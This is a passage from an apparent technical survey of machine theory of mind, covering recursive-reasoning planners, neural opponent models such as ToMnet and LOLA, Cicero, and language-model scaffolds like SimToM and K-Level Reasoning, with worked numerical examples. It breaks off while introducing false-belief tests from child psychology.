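Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz liken adding a level of recursive reasoning to adding detail to any other model, in that the plan is the best one given the detail included. An agent at a fixed level can still fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent. A designer can add levels until predictions of new behaviour stop improving, or until the planner's own choices stop changing. Against people, one or two levels are a reasonable start, because most people take few steps of this reasoning in simpler games.

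The level-0 model affects every level above it, because each level builds on the one below. Suppose the level-0 Ben in Ann's model assumes that she opens a door on every turn. He would then expect the tiger to keep moving, so earlier growls would be useless and he could never be more than 85% sure where it is. This Ben therefore never opens a door, and a level-1 Ann concludes that the tiger stays put as long as she listens.

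The real Ben opens a door after two growls from the left, just as Ann is listening for a third time. She hears a creak but attributes it to her imperfect hearing, since the Ben she imagines never opens doors. She also hears a third growl from the left, which makes her 99.5% sure that the tiger is there. The true probability is only 85%, because the tiger has moved and only the last growl is evidence of where it is now. She expects to gain 9.4 by opening the right door, but will lose 6.5 on average. A level-2 Ben who assumes that Ann reasons this way will also predict her badly, unless she does make this mistake.

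Ann can protect herself by considering several base models. If she had given a 10% chance to a Ben who would open the right door at that point, a creak from the right would have raised that chance to 0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 67%. Each extra base model adds computation at every level, so the most useful are those that would change what Ann does. A designer who has records of how people play can also fit the base model to those records, as Wright and Leyton-Brown did for level-0 rules.

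### Plans that assume mutual consistency

Equilibrium methods need neither a base model nor a maximum depth, but they assume that the players' expectations match. When two drivers meet on a narrow road, both moving to their own left is one equilibrium, and both moving to their own right is another. A driver can't work out from the theory which one the stranger ahead has in mind. She also can't work out from an equilibrium strategy alone how to take advantage of a stranger's mistake.

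Extending the interactive POMDP to infinite depth doesn't solve this. The planner would need a complete model of an opponent that has a complete model of the planner, and Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi point out that this self-reference makes perfect play against every opponent impossible to compute. Hula and colleagues add that an infinite hierarchy doesn't necessarily lead to a Nash equilibrium.

If one designer controls all the agents and they share a goal, she can compute a joint plan in advance and give each agent its part. The joint plan is also very hard to compute, but no agent has to guess how the others reason. An interactive POMDP is more useful when the other agent is a stranger, provided the interaction is short and the designer can list the main ways the stranger might reason.

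## Training a neural network to predict other agents

An interactive POMDP requires a designer to write down how the other agent might reason. A neural network can instead learn to predict other agents from records of their actions. Researchers call any such predictor an opponent model, even when the other agent is a partner.

The designer has to decide what the network observes and what it outputs. In a simulator, the network can observe the whole scene and every move the other agent makes, but on a robot it gets only what the robot's sensors pick up. The output can be a predicted action, a goal or an embedding. A predicted action is easy to check against what the other agent does next. A goal is more useful in new situations, but someone has to list the possible goals. An embedding, which is a list of numbers that summarises the agent, can capture things that nobody thought to list, but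 the numbers are unlabelled.

A designer can train the model that predicts other agents separately or together with the policy that uses it. A separate model can learn from recordings, but it may learn to predict details that don't affect what the policy should do. A model trained only on the policy's reward learns what helps earn that reward, so it may be useless for other tasks.

### An observer trained on many agents

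Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer called ToMnet, which makes predictions but never acts. In each training example, it receives a few past episodes of one agent and the start of a new episode, and predicts what that agent will do next. The agent changes from example to example, so ToMnet has to learn both what agents have in common and how to pick up one agent's peculiarities from a little evidence. It consists of three networks:

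1. The character network turns each past episode into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum is the character embedding.
2. The mental-state network reads the current episode so far, along with the character embedding, and produces a second embedding.
3. The prediction network takes both embeddings and the current state. It outputs a probability for each next action, the chance that the agent will pick up each object, and a map of where it is likely to go.

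The loss for an action is the negative natural log of the probability ToMnet assigned to it, so a probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69 and one of 10% gives a loss of 2.30. Training adjusts all three networks together to reduce the combined loss on actions, objects and maps.

The first agents moved at random, each with its own fixed probabilities for five actions. A number α described how erratic the population was. If an observer has seen an agent go left once, Bayes' rule gives a probability of (1 + α) / (1 + 5α) that it will go left next time. That is 96% in a very predictable population (α = 0.01) and 25% in an erratic one (α = 3). ToMnet came close to the exact answers without having Bayes' rule programmed in, but when it was trained on one population, it made worse predictions about another.

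Rabinowitz and colleagues then used agents that had learned to move through a maze by trial and error. Some were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. They trained ToMnet on 120 agents and had it predict the behaviour of 120 others. The table converts ToMnet's average loss on actions into the typical probability it assigned to the action the agent took.

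| Networks used | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 1.12 | 33% |
| Prediction and mental state | 0.98 | 38% |
| Prediction and character | 0.86 | 42% |
| All three | 0.73 | 48% |

When the full ToMnet received the character embedding of a different agent, the probability it assigned to the correct action fell to 18%, lower than the 20% from guessing evenly among five actions.

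### The hidden swap

In the false-belief experiment, an agent sees its favourite blue object but has to visit a star before coming back for it. When the agent reaches the star, the objects sometimes swap places. The agent sees only a five-by-five area around itself. It rarely turns back to the old location if the swap happens within that area, but if the swap happens further away, it turns back as if nothing had changed.

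ToMnet's input included the whole maze, and so the object's new location, whether or not the agent could see the swap. When the agent couldn't see it, ToMnet still predicted that the agent would go back to the old location. ToMnet did not learn exactly where the agent's view ended, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's behaviour. The results were much the same when its training included no swaps, so ToMnet had not simply memorised how agents respond to them.

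But the observer may have learned regularities of vision and movement rather than anything about beliefs. An agent's next move depends on what is near it and what it passed earlier. An observer that had learned this would predict that a distant swap won't affect the agent's next move, even if it didn't represent the agent as mistaken. Training without swaps doesn't rule this out. A better test would change what the agent knows without changing what is near it, for instance by sending it a message about the swap or by putting a screen between it and a nearby object. The observer would first need to see how agents behave with messages and screens in ordinary episodes.

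Rabinowitz and colleagues also trained ToMnet to predict where an agent believed each object was. The correct answers came from the agents themselves, which the researchers had trained to report their beliefs. An observer can't do this with unfamiliar agents. The reports were a side output that did not affect the agents' actions, so ToMnet could predict a report correctly without having learned what guided those actions.

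*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes Trait-ToM and ToMnet-G, two successors to ToMnet with the same three parts. Later benchmarks take their scenes from studies of infants.

### Using predictions to choose actions

A player needs predictions that improve its own choices. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started with a network that estimates the Q value of each action and added an opponent encoder. The encoder reads features of the opponent's past play, such as how often it has approached or stood still. In one version, several "expert" networks estimate the Q values, and the encoder decides how much weight w each expert gets:

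Q(s, a) = w₁ × Q₁(s, a) + … + w_K × Q_K(s, a)

Suppose that two experts in a football game have learned to specialise in different kinds of opponent without being assigned them. The first expert's values suit an attacking opponent, with 0.6 for blocking and 0.2 for advancing. The second's suit a defender, with 0 for blocking and 0.5 for advancing. If the encoder gives the experts weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the combined value is 0.54 for blocking and 0.23 for advancing, so the player blocks. If the weights change to 0.3 and 0.7, the combined value is 0.18 for blocking and 0.41 for advancing, so the player advances.

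He and colleagues tested their players in a simple football game against an opponent that either attacked or defended. These are the average rewards, where a goal is worth 1:

| Player | Against the attacker | Against the defender |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only against the attacker | 0.897 | 0.480 |
| Trained only against the defender | −0.272 | 0.504 |
| Trained against both, no encoder | 0.811 | 0.498 |
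| Trained against both, with encoder and experts | 0.870 | 0.486 |

The encoder recovered most of what the general player lost against the attacker, but slightly reduced performance against the defender. In a quiz game based on records of real players, it raised the average score per question from 0.95 to 1.29. According to *BRExIt* (2022), later work merged the encoder and the value network into one. *BRExIt* also uses learned opponent models inside tree search.

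An agent can also use its own policy as the opponent model. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built a policy network that takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other's goal. In their coin game, each player has a secret colour. Both players gain from coins in either player's colour and lose from coins in a third colour. Suppose the partner steps towards an orange coin:

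1. The agent runs its own network from the partner's position, with the two goals swapped, to get the probability of that step under its current guess.
2. It adjusts the guess to make the step more probable, leaving the network's weights alone. It does this ten times per move.
3. It puts the colour that now ranks highest into its own decision.

The method resembles inverse planning, but it uses the agent's own policy instead of a model of how the partner plans. The agent collected more coins in its partner's colour than in the third colour. Agents with ordinary action predictors did not, although they predicted the partner's next move correctly about half the time, so an agent can make fair predictions and still fail to use them. Across three games, the method settled on the right goal in about 60–80% of episodes. It assumes that the other agent would act as the agent itself would. Premack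 and Woodruff had to consider whether Sarah made the same assumption.

Both methods need to see what the other agent does. Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, removed this requirement once training is over. During training, an encoder turns the agent's own observations and actions into an embedding. From this, a decoder tries to reconstruct what the other agent saw and did. The loss is

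(reconstructed observation − true observation)² − log P(true action),

averaged over the episode. The simulator supplies the true values. Afterwards the designer discards the decoder, and the agent acts on its own observation and the embedding.

In one game, an agent has to go to the landmark of its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. The agent sends messages and watches how the partner reacts. After ten steps, the reconstruction contained the right colour more than 90% of the time. In all three games, rewards were closer to those of an agent with full access to the other's observations and actions than to those of an agent with no explicit model. However, the other agents in the tests followed the same ten policies as in training.

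### Shaping what the other agent learns

These models treat the other agent's policy as fixed, at least for an episode. If both agents are learning, each one's behaviour also affects what the other learns. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method, LOLA, that takes this into account. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the parameters of Ann's and Ben's policies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected rewards. An ordinary learner changes its parameters in whatever direction raises its own reward. LOLA adds a second term:

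θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here δ is Ann's step size and η is Ben's assumed learning rate. ∇₂V₁ measures how much Ann gains when Ben's parameters change, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how a change in Ann's parameters changes what Ben learns.

Suppose Ben does Ann a favour with probability y, and she returns it with probability x. Each favour takes 1 from the giver's reward and adds 3 to the receiver's, so Ann's expected reward is V₁ = y(3 − x) and Ben's is V₂ = y(3x − 1). Both probabilities start at 0.5. At that point, Ann's expected reward falls at a rate of 0.5 as x increases, so an ordinary learner in her position returns fewer favours. Once x drops below one third, Ben loses more than he gains on average by doing favours, so he learns to stop, and both rewards fall to zero.

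With η = 0.2, LOLA's second term is 0.2 × 2.5 × 3 = 1.5. The 2.5 is how fast Ann's payoff rises with y, and the 3 is how fast Ben's reward for doing favours rises with x. The total is now +1, so Ann returns more favours. The total stays positive until both always do favours and earn 2 each.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player receives −1 per round for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection. Two ordinary learners averaged −1.98, and two LOLA learners averaged −1.06. In 81% of cases the LOLA learners played tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move. The learners in this test could calculate exactly how each policy affected both rewards. In a harder game, LOLA players took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time when they could read each other's parameters, but only about 60% when they had to estimate those parameters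 from behaviour.

LOLA assumes that the other player is an ordinary learner. If Ben's policy were fixed, extra favours would lower Ann's payoff without changing his behaviour. If Ben also uses LOLA, both are wrong about each other. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each tries to shape the other without expecting to be shaped. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) traces LOLA's failures to this behaviour and restores a term that LOLA leaves out. *LOQA* (2024) lists further fixes. Modelling the opponent as a LOLA learner did not help in Foerster and colleagues' tests. A player that used this model earned −1.17 against an ordinary LOLA player, less than the −1.04 that LOLA players earned against each other.

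### Prediction and planning in Cicero

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time. Each player has to predict which promises the others will keep. Meta's Diplomacy team built a program called Cicero for this game, and described it in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (2022). Cicero works in a loop:

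1. A network trained on human games predicts everyone's orders from the board and the messages.
2. A planning algorithm shifts each prediction towards orders that would pay that player more.
3. Cicero chooses orders that do well against these predictions and are still fairly close to human play.
4. A language model writes messages that fit the planned orders, and filters remove poor ones.

For the second step, let h(a) be the probability that the human-trained network gives to order a, and c a setting for how strongly to trust it:

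P(a) ∝ h(a) × exp(Q(a) / c)

Suppose the network gives France a 70% chance of supporting Cicero and a 30% chance of attacking. Supporting is worth 0.4 to France and attacking 0.6. With c = 0.2, the weights are 0.7 × e² = 5.2 and 0.3 × e³ = 6.0, so the chance of an attack rises to 54%. With a very large c, it would stay close to 30%.

Imitation alone would leave Cicero open to manipulation, because the network learns which messages usually go with which moves, and a rival could send the messages that go with one move and then make another. Training Cicero only against copies of itself could produce conventions that people don't follow. In 40 online games, Cicero averaged a score of 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. That result reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much the predictions contributed. Critics have disputed the team's claim that Cicero was largely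 honest.

### Inferring an opponent from the record of play

Sequence models can adapt to an opponent by reading the history of the game, without any change to their weights. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) applies this to repeated negotiation by giving a language model the record of past rounds and instructing it to play the opponent, so the model doesn't have to be retrained after every round. When the model is unsure, its predictions lean towards outcomes that favour the negotiator. This might encourage the negotiator to try ambitious offers, but one who took the predictions literally would ask for too much.

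*SOM* (2026) has a language model work through a causal graph of the opponent's decision, from observation to action, with examples of that opponent's earlier behaviour at each step. *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (2026) trains a transformer network to turn past observations into a map of where the opponent is probably heading. The label is the food the opponent eventually reached, or its final position if it reached none. These labels are easy to obtain, but they will be wrong when an opponent changes its mind or fails to reach its goal.

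An agent can win a game without modeling its opponent correctly. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) examines this in a hiding-and-seeking game with Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model. One experiment trained the model to track the opponent's hidden state from round to round. During training it received the true previous state, but in the test it had to use its own previous answer. It completed 58 of 60 ten-round matches. In the other two, an invalid answer in round two left it with no previous state to use for the remaining eight rounds, so a model that reuses its own estimates needs a way to recover from a bad one.

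### Signs that the model is wrong

After training only against the defender, the football player built by He and colleagues lost more than it won against the unfamiliar attacker. Testing on new individuals won't necessarily reveal this problem. ToMnet's 120 test agents were new, but they came from the same training procedure as the agents it learned from. A designer should therefore keep whole types of agent out of training and test on those. If the model's loss is higher than the loss from giving every action equal probability (1.61 with five actions), the model is confidently wrong and the player would do better without it.

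Opponents may also change during play. Suppose Ben cooperates in 80 of 100 rounds and then stops. Twenty rounds later, his overall cooperation rate is still 67%, but his rate over the last 20 rounds is zero. If he hasn't changed, though, using only the last 20 rounds gives a noisier estimate, with a standard error of 9 percentage points instead of 4 for 100 rounds. Foerster and colleagues fitted their opponent model to recent moves so that it could track changes in the opponent. *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* uses the overall average and argues that the player can still adapt. If the recent prediction loss is well above the long-run loss, the opponent may have changed.

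Another danger is acting on a guess as if it were certain. Raileanu and colleagues' agent passes only its top-ranked goal to its policy, so it treats a 40% guess the same as a 98% one. Papoudakis and colleagues describe a red agent whose embedding indicated blue by the seventh step. It headed for the blue landmark but kept sending messages, and its partner's reactions corrected the mistake after the tenth step. If it had stopped communicating when it first settled on a colour, it would have had much less evidence to correct the mistake.

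### Exploiting a weakness without becoming exploitable

Acting on even an accurate prediction can be dangerous if the opponent is setting a trap. Suppose Ann and Ben play matching pennies for 1 point a round, and Ann wins if the coins match. Her model predicts that Ben will play heads 70% of the time. If she always played heads, she would gain an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points per round. But if Ben switches to tails, she loses 1 point per round until she notices. Playing heads at random half the time would average zero points, whatever he does.

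Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling proposed a compromise for poker in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2008). The player plans against an imaginary opponent who follows the model with probability p and otherwise plays the best reply to the player's strategy. For Ann, always playing heads is then worth 0.4p − (1 − p), or 1.4p − 1, so she should exploit Ben only if p, her trust in the model, is above about 71%. Games with more options allow strategies between full exploitation and safe play. According to Papoudakis and colleagues, poker programs have also prepared several counter-strategies in advance and used the results of play to choose among them.

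*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) shows that a player can exploit an opponent and still be sure of her equilibrium payoff on average, as long as she risks no more than the opponent's mistakes have already given her, not counting luck. If a poker opponent folds an unbeatable hand, she can risk that gain by relying on her model of him. In matching pennies, her equilibrium strategy gains nothing from Ben's mistakes, so she can't exploit him safely. The guarantee also requires that one player's gain be the other's loss. In a negotiation or in Diplomacy, an equilibrium strategy doesn't protect a player from others who choose differently.

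## Making a language model reason explicitly about others

A designer using a language model may not need to train a separate network to predict other agents, because the model has already learned from a great deal of text about what people do and why. But if she asks only one direct question about a character in a story, the model may answer from the facts of the story without accounting for what the character knows. To make the model reason about that explicitly, she can change the prompt, write a program that calls the model several times (a scaffold), or train the model further. Developers usually measure the computation used in calls or in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

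Many of the experiments on scaffolds used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which are now outdated. The results still show how scaffolds work and where they fail, but not how much a current model would gain from them.

### Hiding what a character missed

*Think Twice* (Wilf, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SimToM, the scaffold that takes the least compute. It uses two model calls. In the first, the model is given the story and lists the events a character knows about. In the second, it is given only those events, followed by the question.

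In one example, a woman fills a cup with whole milk, and a man swaps it for oat milk while she isn't looking. She then adds cinnamon and the customer gets the drink. When asked which latte she believes the customer got, a model given the whole story often answers "oat milk and cinnamon". With SimToM, the first call returns only the events she knows about, which are the whole milk, the cinnamon and the serving. The second call's input doesn't include the oat milk, so the model answers "whole milk and cinnamon".

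The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions answered correctly on two sets of short stories, ToMi and BigToM. Guessing would score 50%.

| Method | GPT-3.5, ToMi | GPT-3.5, BigToM | GPT-4, ToMi | GPT-4, BigToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67 | 41 | 26 | 89 |
| Chain of thought (reasoning written out before the answer) | 34 | 56 | 74 | 93 |
| SimToM | 81 | 71 | 88 | 92 |

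The second call alone doesn't explain the gain. When GPT-3.5 wrote out general reasoning in one call and answered in another, it scored 32% and 37%. Putting both SimToM steps into a single prompt gave 59% and 51%, perhaps because the events the model was supposed to ignore were still in the prompt. When people did the filtering, GPT-3.5 scored 96% on both sets, so most of its remaining mistakes came from the first step. GPT-4 did no better with SimToM than with chain of thought on BigToM, but it had generated the BigToM stories, which may have raised its scores.

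If the filter drops a fact that the character knows, the second call can't recover it. For example, if Ann misses the move but later reads a note about it, a filter that keeps only what she saw happen will remove the note, and the model will predict that she looks in the drawer. The filter can also add information. When Wilf and colleagues tried 30 questions about real-life situations, where the text doesn't list everything a person knows, GPT-3.5 sometimes made up the person's perspective.

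### Keeping a graph for each character

SimToM filters the story for one character, so in a question about what Ben thinks Ann believes, the model still has to work out Ann's view. SymbolicToM, the method in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind* (2023), prepares the nested views in advance. It keeps one graph of the true situation, one for each character's view, and one for each chain of characters, such as what Ben thinks Ann believes. Each graph holds links such as "notebook, in, drawer".

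For every sentence, the program extracts what happened and who witnessed it. It updates a character's graph only if that character was a witness, and a chain's graph only if everyone in the chain was. In the original notebook story, Ben sees Carol move the notebook, but Ann doesn't see it. Ben's graph changes to "cupboard", while the graph for Ben's view of Ann stays at "drawer". When asked where Ben thinks Ann believes the notebook is, the program retrieves the graph for Ben's view of Ann and turns it into the sentence "The notebook is in the drawer". It also simplifies the question to "Where is the notebook?", which is easy for the language model to answer from that sentence.

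This update rule assumes that people who see an event also know who else saw it. If Ann watches through the window without Ben knowing, the program counts both as witnesses and changes what Ben thinks Ann believes to "cupboard", when it should stay at "drawer". The number of graphs also grows quickly. Four characters need 16 graphs for first- and second-order beliefs, and 52 with third-order beliefs, even without chains in which the same name appears twice in a row.

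*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) retested prompts based on both methods, using three open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. On three of the four benchmarks, the best prompt for each model raised accuracy by 0.2 to 6.3 percentage points. Even these figures overstate the benefit, because the researchers picked the best prompt after seeing the scores.

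A simpler prompt helped more on the fourth benchmark, SimpleToM. Llama 3.1 8B identified a character's mental state 99.4% of the time but correctly predicted the character's behaviour only 28.9% of the time. A reminder of the mental state in the prompt raised the second figure to 63.2%.

### Simulating the other players

In a game, the best choice depends on what the other players will choose, which may depend on what they expect. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *K-Level Reasoning*, turned the level-k model into a series of language model calls. They tested it with GPT-4 in a guessing game where five players pick numbers from 1 to 100 and the target is 0.8 times the average.

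At K = 2, the program opens a new session for each of the four opponents, gives the model that opponent's past choices, and asks it to choose as that player. Suppose all four sessions return 40, and a final call that receives these predictions returns 32. If the predictions are right, the average will be 38.4 and the target 30.7, so 32 wins. At K = 3, each simulated opponent first simulates its own opponents.

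K is one higher than the usual level number because a K = 1 player simply answers the prompt. If level-0 players average 50, a level-1 player (K = 2) should guess 40 and a level-2 player (K = 3) should guess 32. GPT-4's first guesses averaged 38.4 at K = 2 and 32.8 at K = 3, so the scaffold produced about the intended depth of reasoning.

| Method | Rounds won | Tokens per game |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 16% | 14,900 |
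| Chain of thought | 42% | 25,100 |
| Predict the others and choose, in one call | 40% | 32,100 |
| Criticise and revise one's own answer | 37% | 152,400 |
| K-Level Reasoning, K = 2 | 65% | 124,900 |

Self-criticism used more tokens than K-Level Reasoning and won far fewer rounds, so K-Level Reasoning's advantage came from how it used tokens rather than how many it used. Predictions about the opponents were also more accurate when made in separate sessions than when made in the same call as the choice.

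Deeper reasoning helped only against opponents who also reasoned more deeply. Moving from K = 2 to K = 3 raised the win rate from 52% to 60% against K = 2 players, but lowered it from 82% to 77% against players who answered directly. With only ten games per pairing, these differences may be partly chance. The increase in computation is more certain. If the program repeats every simulation, a decision takes 5 calls at K = 2, 21 at K = 3 and 85 at K = 4.

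In the guessing game, mistakes in the lowest-level predictions shrink because each step multiplies them by about 0.8. In rock-paper-scissors, a wrong prediction at the lowest level changes the choice at every level above it. Even accurate simulation can leave everyone worse off. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, two K = 1 players cooperated in all ten games, while two K = 3 players defected in all ten.

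### Testing guesses about a partner

An agent that meets the same partner repeatedly can check its guesses. Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, built a GPT-4 agent that does this in words. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where players walk around collecting resources, the input might be a record in which the opponent has mostly played rock. The model writes the hypothesis "this player always plays rock", predicts rock for the next round, and plans to collect paper. Each hypothesis has a score V, which the program updates after every round:

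V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V),

where r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on a hypothesis once V reaches 0.7. From a starting score of 0, four correct predictions in a row take V to 0.30, 0.51, 0.66 and 0.76. One mistake then drops it to 0.23, and the hypothesis needs three more correct predictions to pass again.

The agent averaged a reward of 50.5 against an opponent that always played rock, compared with 15.6 for a similar agent that planned without hypotheses. Against an opponent that always played whatever beat the agent's last move, the two scored similarly, at 23.2 and 21.1. In a cooking game with a skilled partner, the agent with hypotheses averaged 628 and the one without averaged 403. Each average is over five episodes.

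Understanding its partner did not always help the GPT-4 agent outperform a conventionally trained network. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a partner who always cooperated, the agent earned 78.7 and the network earned 102.5. Cross and colleagues report that their agent often found good hypotheses but wasted time walking across the map to collect resources.

The scoring rule suits predictable partners. A hypothesis that is right with probability p has an average score of 2p − 1, so it must be right 85% of the time to average the passing score of 0.7. If Ben plays heads 70% of the time, the hypothesis "Ben plays heads" averages only 0.4, although Ann could benefit from knowing that he favors heads. When no hypothesis passes, the agent uses its newest one, which may be worse than an earlier one.

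Each update takes eight calls until a hypothesis passes, and two afterwards. A 1,000-step episode cost about $10 at the time, compared with $4 for the agent without hypotheses. The most expensive episodes tended to have lower rewards, mainly because the agent kept generating new hypotheses when none of the old ones worked.

### Trying out offers on a simulated opponent

*Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* combines a record of past play with a search over possible offers. In its main game, a buyer can pay up to 63 for an item that costs the seller 43 to produce, and neither knows the other's limit. They have ten turns to agree on a price, then negotiate again in the next episode. When two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash played 20 episodes with the full history in their prompts, their results mostly didn't improve.

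The scaffold does the following on each of its turns:

1. The negotiating model lists five different strategies and writes an offer for each.
2. For each offer, the negotiating model and a simulated opponent play out the rest of the episode.
3. The program sends the offer that led to the highest simulated reward.

Suppose the buyer is choosing between offering 53 and offering 46 while citing a cheaper rival. In the simulations, the seller accepts 53 at once, which gives the buyer a reward of 10. The seller responds to 46 with a counteroffer of 50, which the buyer accepts for a reward of 13. The program therefore sends the offer of 46.

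The table shows how much each method added to a model's average reward, compared with the same model without it. The margins of error are about 1 to 2.5 points.

| Method | Claude Sonnet 4, buyer | Claude Sonnet 4, seller | Qwen3, buyer | Qwen3, seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More thinking | +2.0 | −1.5 | −0.4 | +11.2 |
| Five offers, and a model picks one | +0.7 | +2.1 | +4.1 | +18.1 |
| Five offers, simulated within one response | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.6 | +11.1 |
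| Five offers, with a separate simulated opponent | +3.0 | +2.8 | +10.0 | +18.5 |

Simulating the opponent separately scored higher than having the model think more in every column, although Claude's one-point advantage as a buyer is within the margin of error. The study did not give the methods equal token budgets, so extra computation may explain part of the advantage. Comparing simulation with having a model pick from five offers is a fairer test. In that comparison, simulation added 2.3 and 6.0 points for the buyers but less than one point for the sellers, who gained mostly from having several offers to choose from.

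The method uses a lot of tokens. With Gemini, testing four offers per turn raised the total from about 25,000 to 278,000 tokens and increased the reward by 12.1. Testing ten offers used about 707,000 tokens, but the reward gain was only slightly larger, at 12.7. Running the simulations in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the number of tokens.

Errors in the simulated opponent add up over the remaining turns. If the total error in its reply probabilities is at most 5 percentage points per turn, and the opponent has four turns left, the estimated value of a plan can be off by up to 20% of the reward range. This guarantee is better than any that exists for deeply nested beliefs, but only if the designer knows how accurate the simulation is.

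A simulated opponent may also behave too much like the model simulating it. When both negotiators ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, the researchers used the smaller Flash-Lite to simulate the opponent, because a model has an unfair advantage when it simulates its own copy. Gemini still gained 4 to 7 points on average against Claude, Qwen and Llama. But all these opponents were language models. A person might be offended by an offer of 46 and walk away, and a simulation that has learned only from agreeable opponents may not predict that.

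### From examples to new weights

Before training a model, a designer can put a few answered questions in the prompt. Saxena and colleagues compared this with using the same questions to make a small, temporary change to the model's weights. On Hi-ToM's nested-belief questions, examples in the prompt raised Llama's accuracy from 41% to 60%, and the weight change raised it to 54%. For GPT-oss 20B, the weight change helped more, raising accuracy from 33% to 47%, while examples raised it to 40%.

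The examples came from the same group of stories as the test question, so a designer needs correct answers about very similar cases. Examples can also improve accuracy on one kind of question while reducing it on another. On SimpleToM, they raised Llama's accuracy at predicting behaviour from 29% to 66%, but lowered its accuracy at judging that behaviour from 26% to 14%.

Reinforcement learning changes the weights permanently. The model writes several answers to a question, a program checks them against the key, and training makes the better ones more likely. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training signal for answer i is

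A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r,

where r_i is the answer's reward. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the right ones get +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question.

If the program checks only the final answer, it also rewards shortcuts. If Ann misses the move in most of the training stories, a model that always names the notebook's first location will earn most of the rewards but fail when Ann watches the move. *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) checked for this problem by training a small model on some theory-of-mind benchmarks and testing it on others, and found that the ability did not generalise.

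In *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models to write short if-then rules, such as "if Ann did not see the move, she will look in the drawer". Across four benchmarks, this method beat prompting, training on correct answers, and free-form reasoning. Rules from models with at least 3 billion parameters also improved the answers of GPT-4o-mini, which had not had this training.

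This does not overturn the 2025 finding, because a model can still score higher on a benchmark by using a shortcut that works there. The transfer to GPT-4o-mini is better evidence that the rules contain something useful, but a rule as specific as the one about Ann also supplies the answer. A stricter test would apply rules learned from one kind of story to another kind. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) also addresses how to make this training robust.

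### When a scaffold is worth its cost

A scaffold helps little when a model can't carry out the steps, or when it already does them unprompted. In Zhang and colleagues' guessing game against fixed computer strategies, K-Level Reasoning raised the win rate of a small Llama model from 13% to 18%, and GPT-4's from 26% to 65%. The small model probably couldn't carry out the separate steps well enough. In a set of social role-plays, the same scaffold raised Llama 3.1 70B's overall score from 2.98 to 3.52, but the stronger GPT-4o's only from 3.51 to 3.59, which was not a significant change. Many current models reason at length before they answer, which helped a lot in You and colleagues' tests, so they may need less help than GPT-4 did.

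A designer can test whether a scaffold for one reasoning step might help by giving the model the correct result of that step. If a correct filter or a correct prediction of the opponent barely improves the final answer, a scaffold for that step isn't worth building. If it helps a lot, she should check whether the model can do the step reliably in a separate call, then compare the scaffold with the same model thinking for as many tokens, on cases she didn't use to design the scaffold. The scaffold is worth using if it still gives better answers and the improvement is worth more than the extra calls cost. An extra 250,000 tokens per negotiation may be worth paying for when the purchase is a company, but not when it is a lamp.

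## Designing a test, with lessons from children and apes

To find out whether a scaffold or a trained network has improved a machine's theory of mind, a designer needs a test that the machine can't pass without one. Psychologists began building such tests for children in the early 1980s and later built them for infants and apes. Critics kept finding ways to pass the tests without thinking about anyone's mind, or to fail them despite understanding it, and experimenters added controls to rule these out. Most of these controls are also useful for testing machines.

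### Three tests and their control questions

In 1983, the psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned Dennett's proposal into a test for children. Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and goes out to play. While he is away, his mother moves it to a drawer. A child passes this change-of-location test by saying that Maxi will look in the cupboard. In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used a version with dolls in which Sally puts a marble in her basket and Anne moves it to a box.

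In the unexpected-contents test, a child opens a crayon box, finds sweets in it, and has to say what Mary, who hasn't looked inside, will think it contains. In a second-order test that Perner and Wimmer published in 1985, John and Mary see an ice-cream van in the park. The driver later tells each of them separately that he is moving to the church, so John doesn't know that Mary knows. The child has to say where John thinks Mary will go for ice cream, and the answer is the park.

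A child can give any of these answers for the wrong reason, so experimenters also ask control questions.

| Test | Control question | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Change of location | Where did Maxi put the chocolate? | The child has forgotten how the story began |
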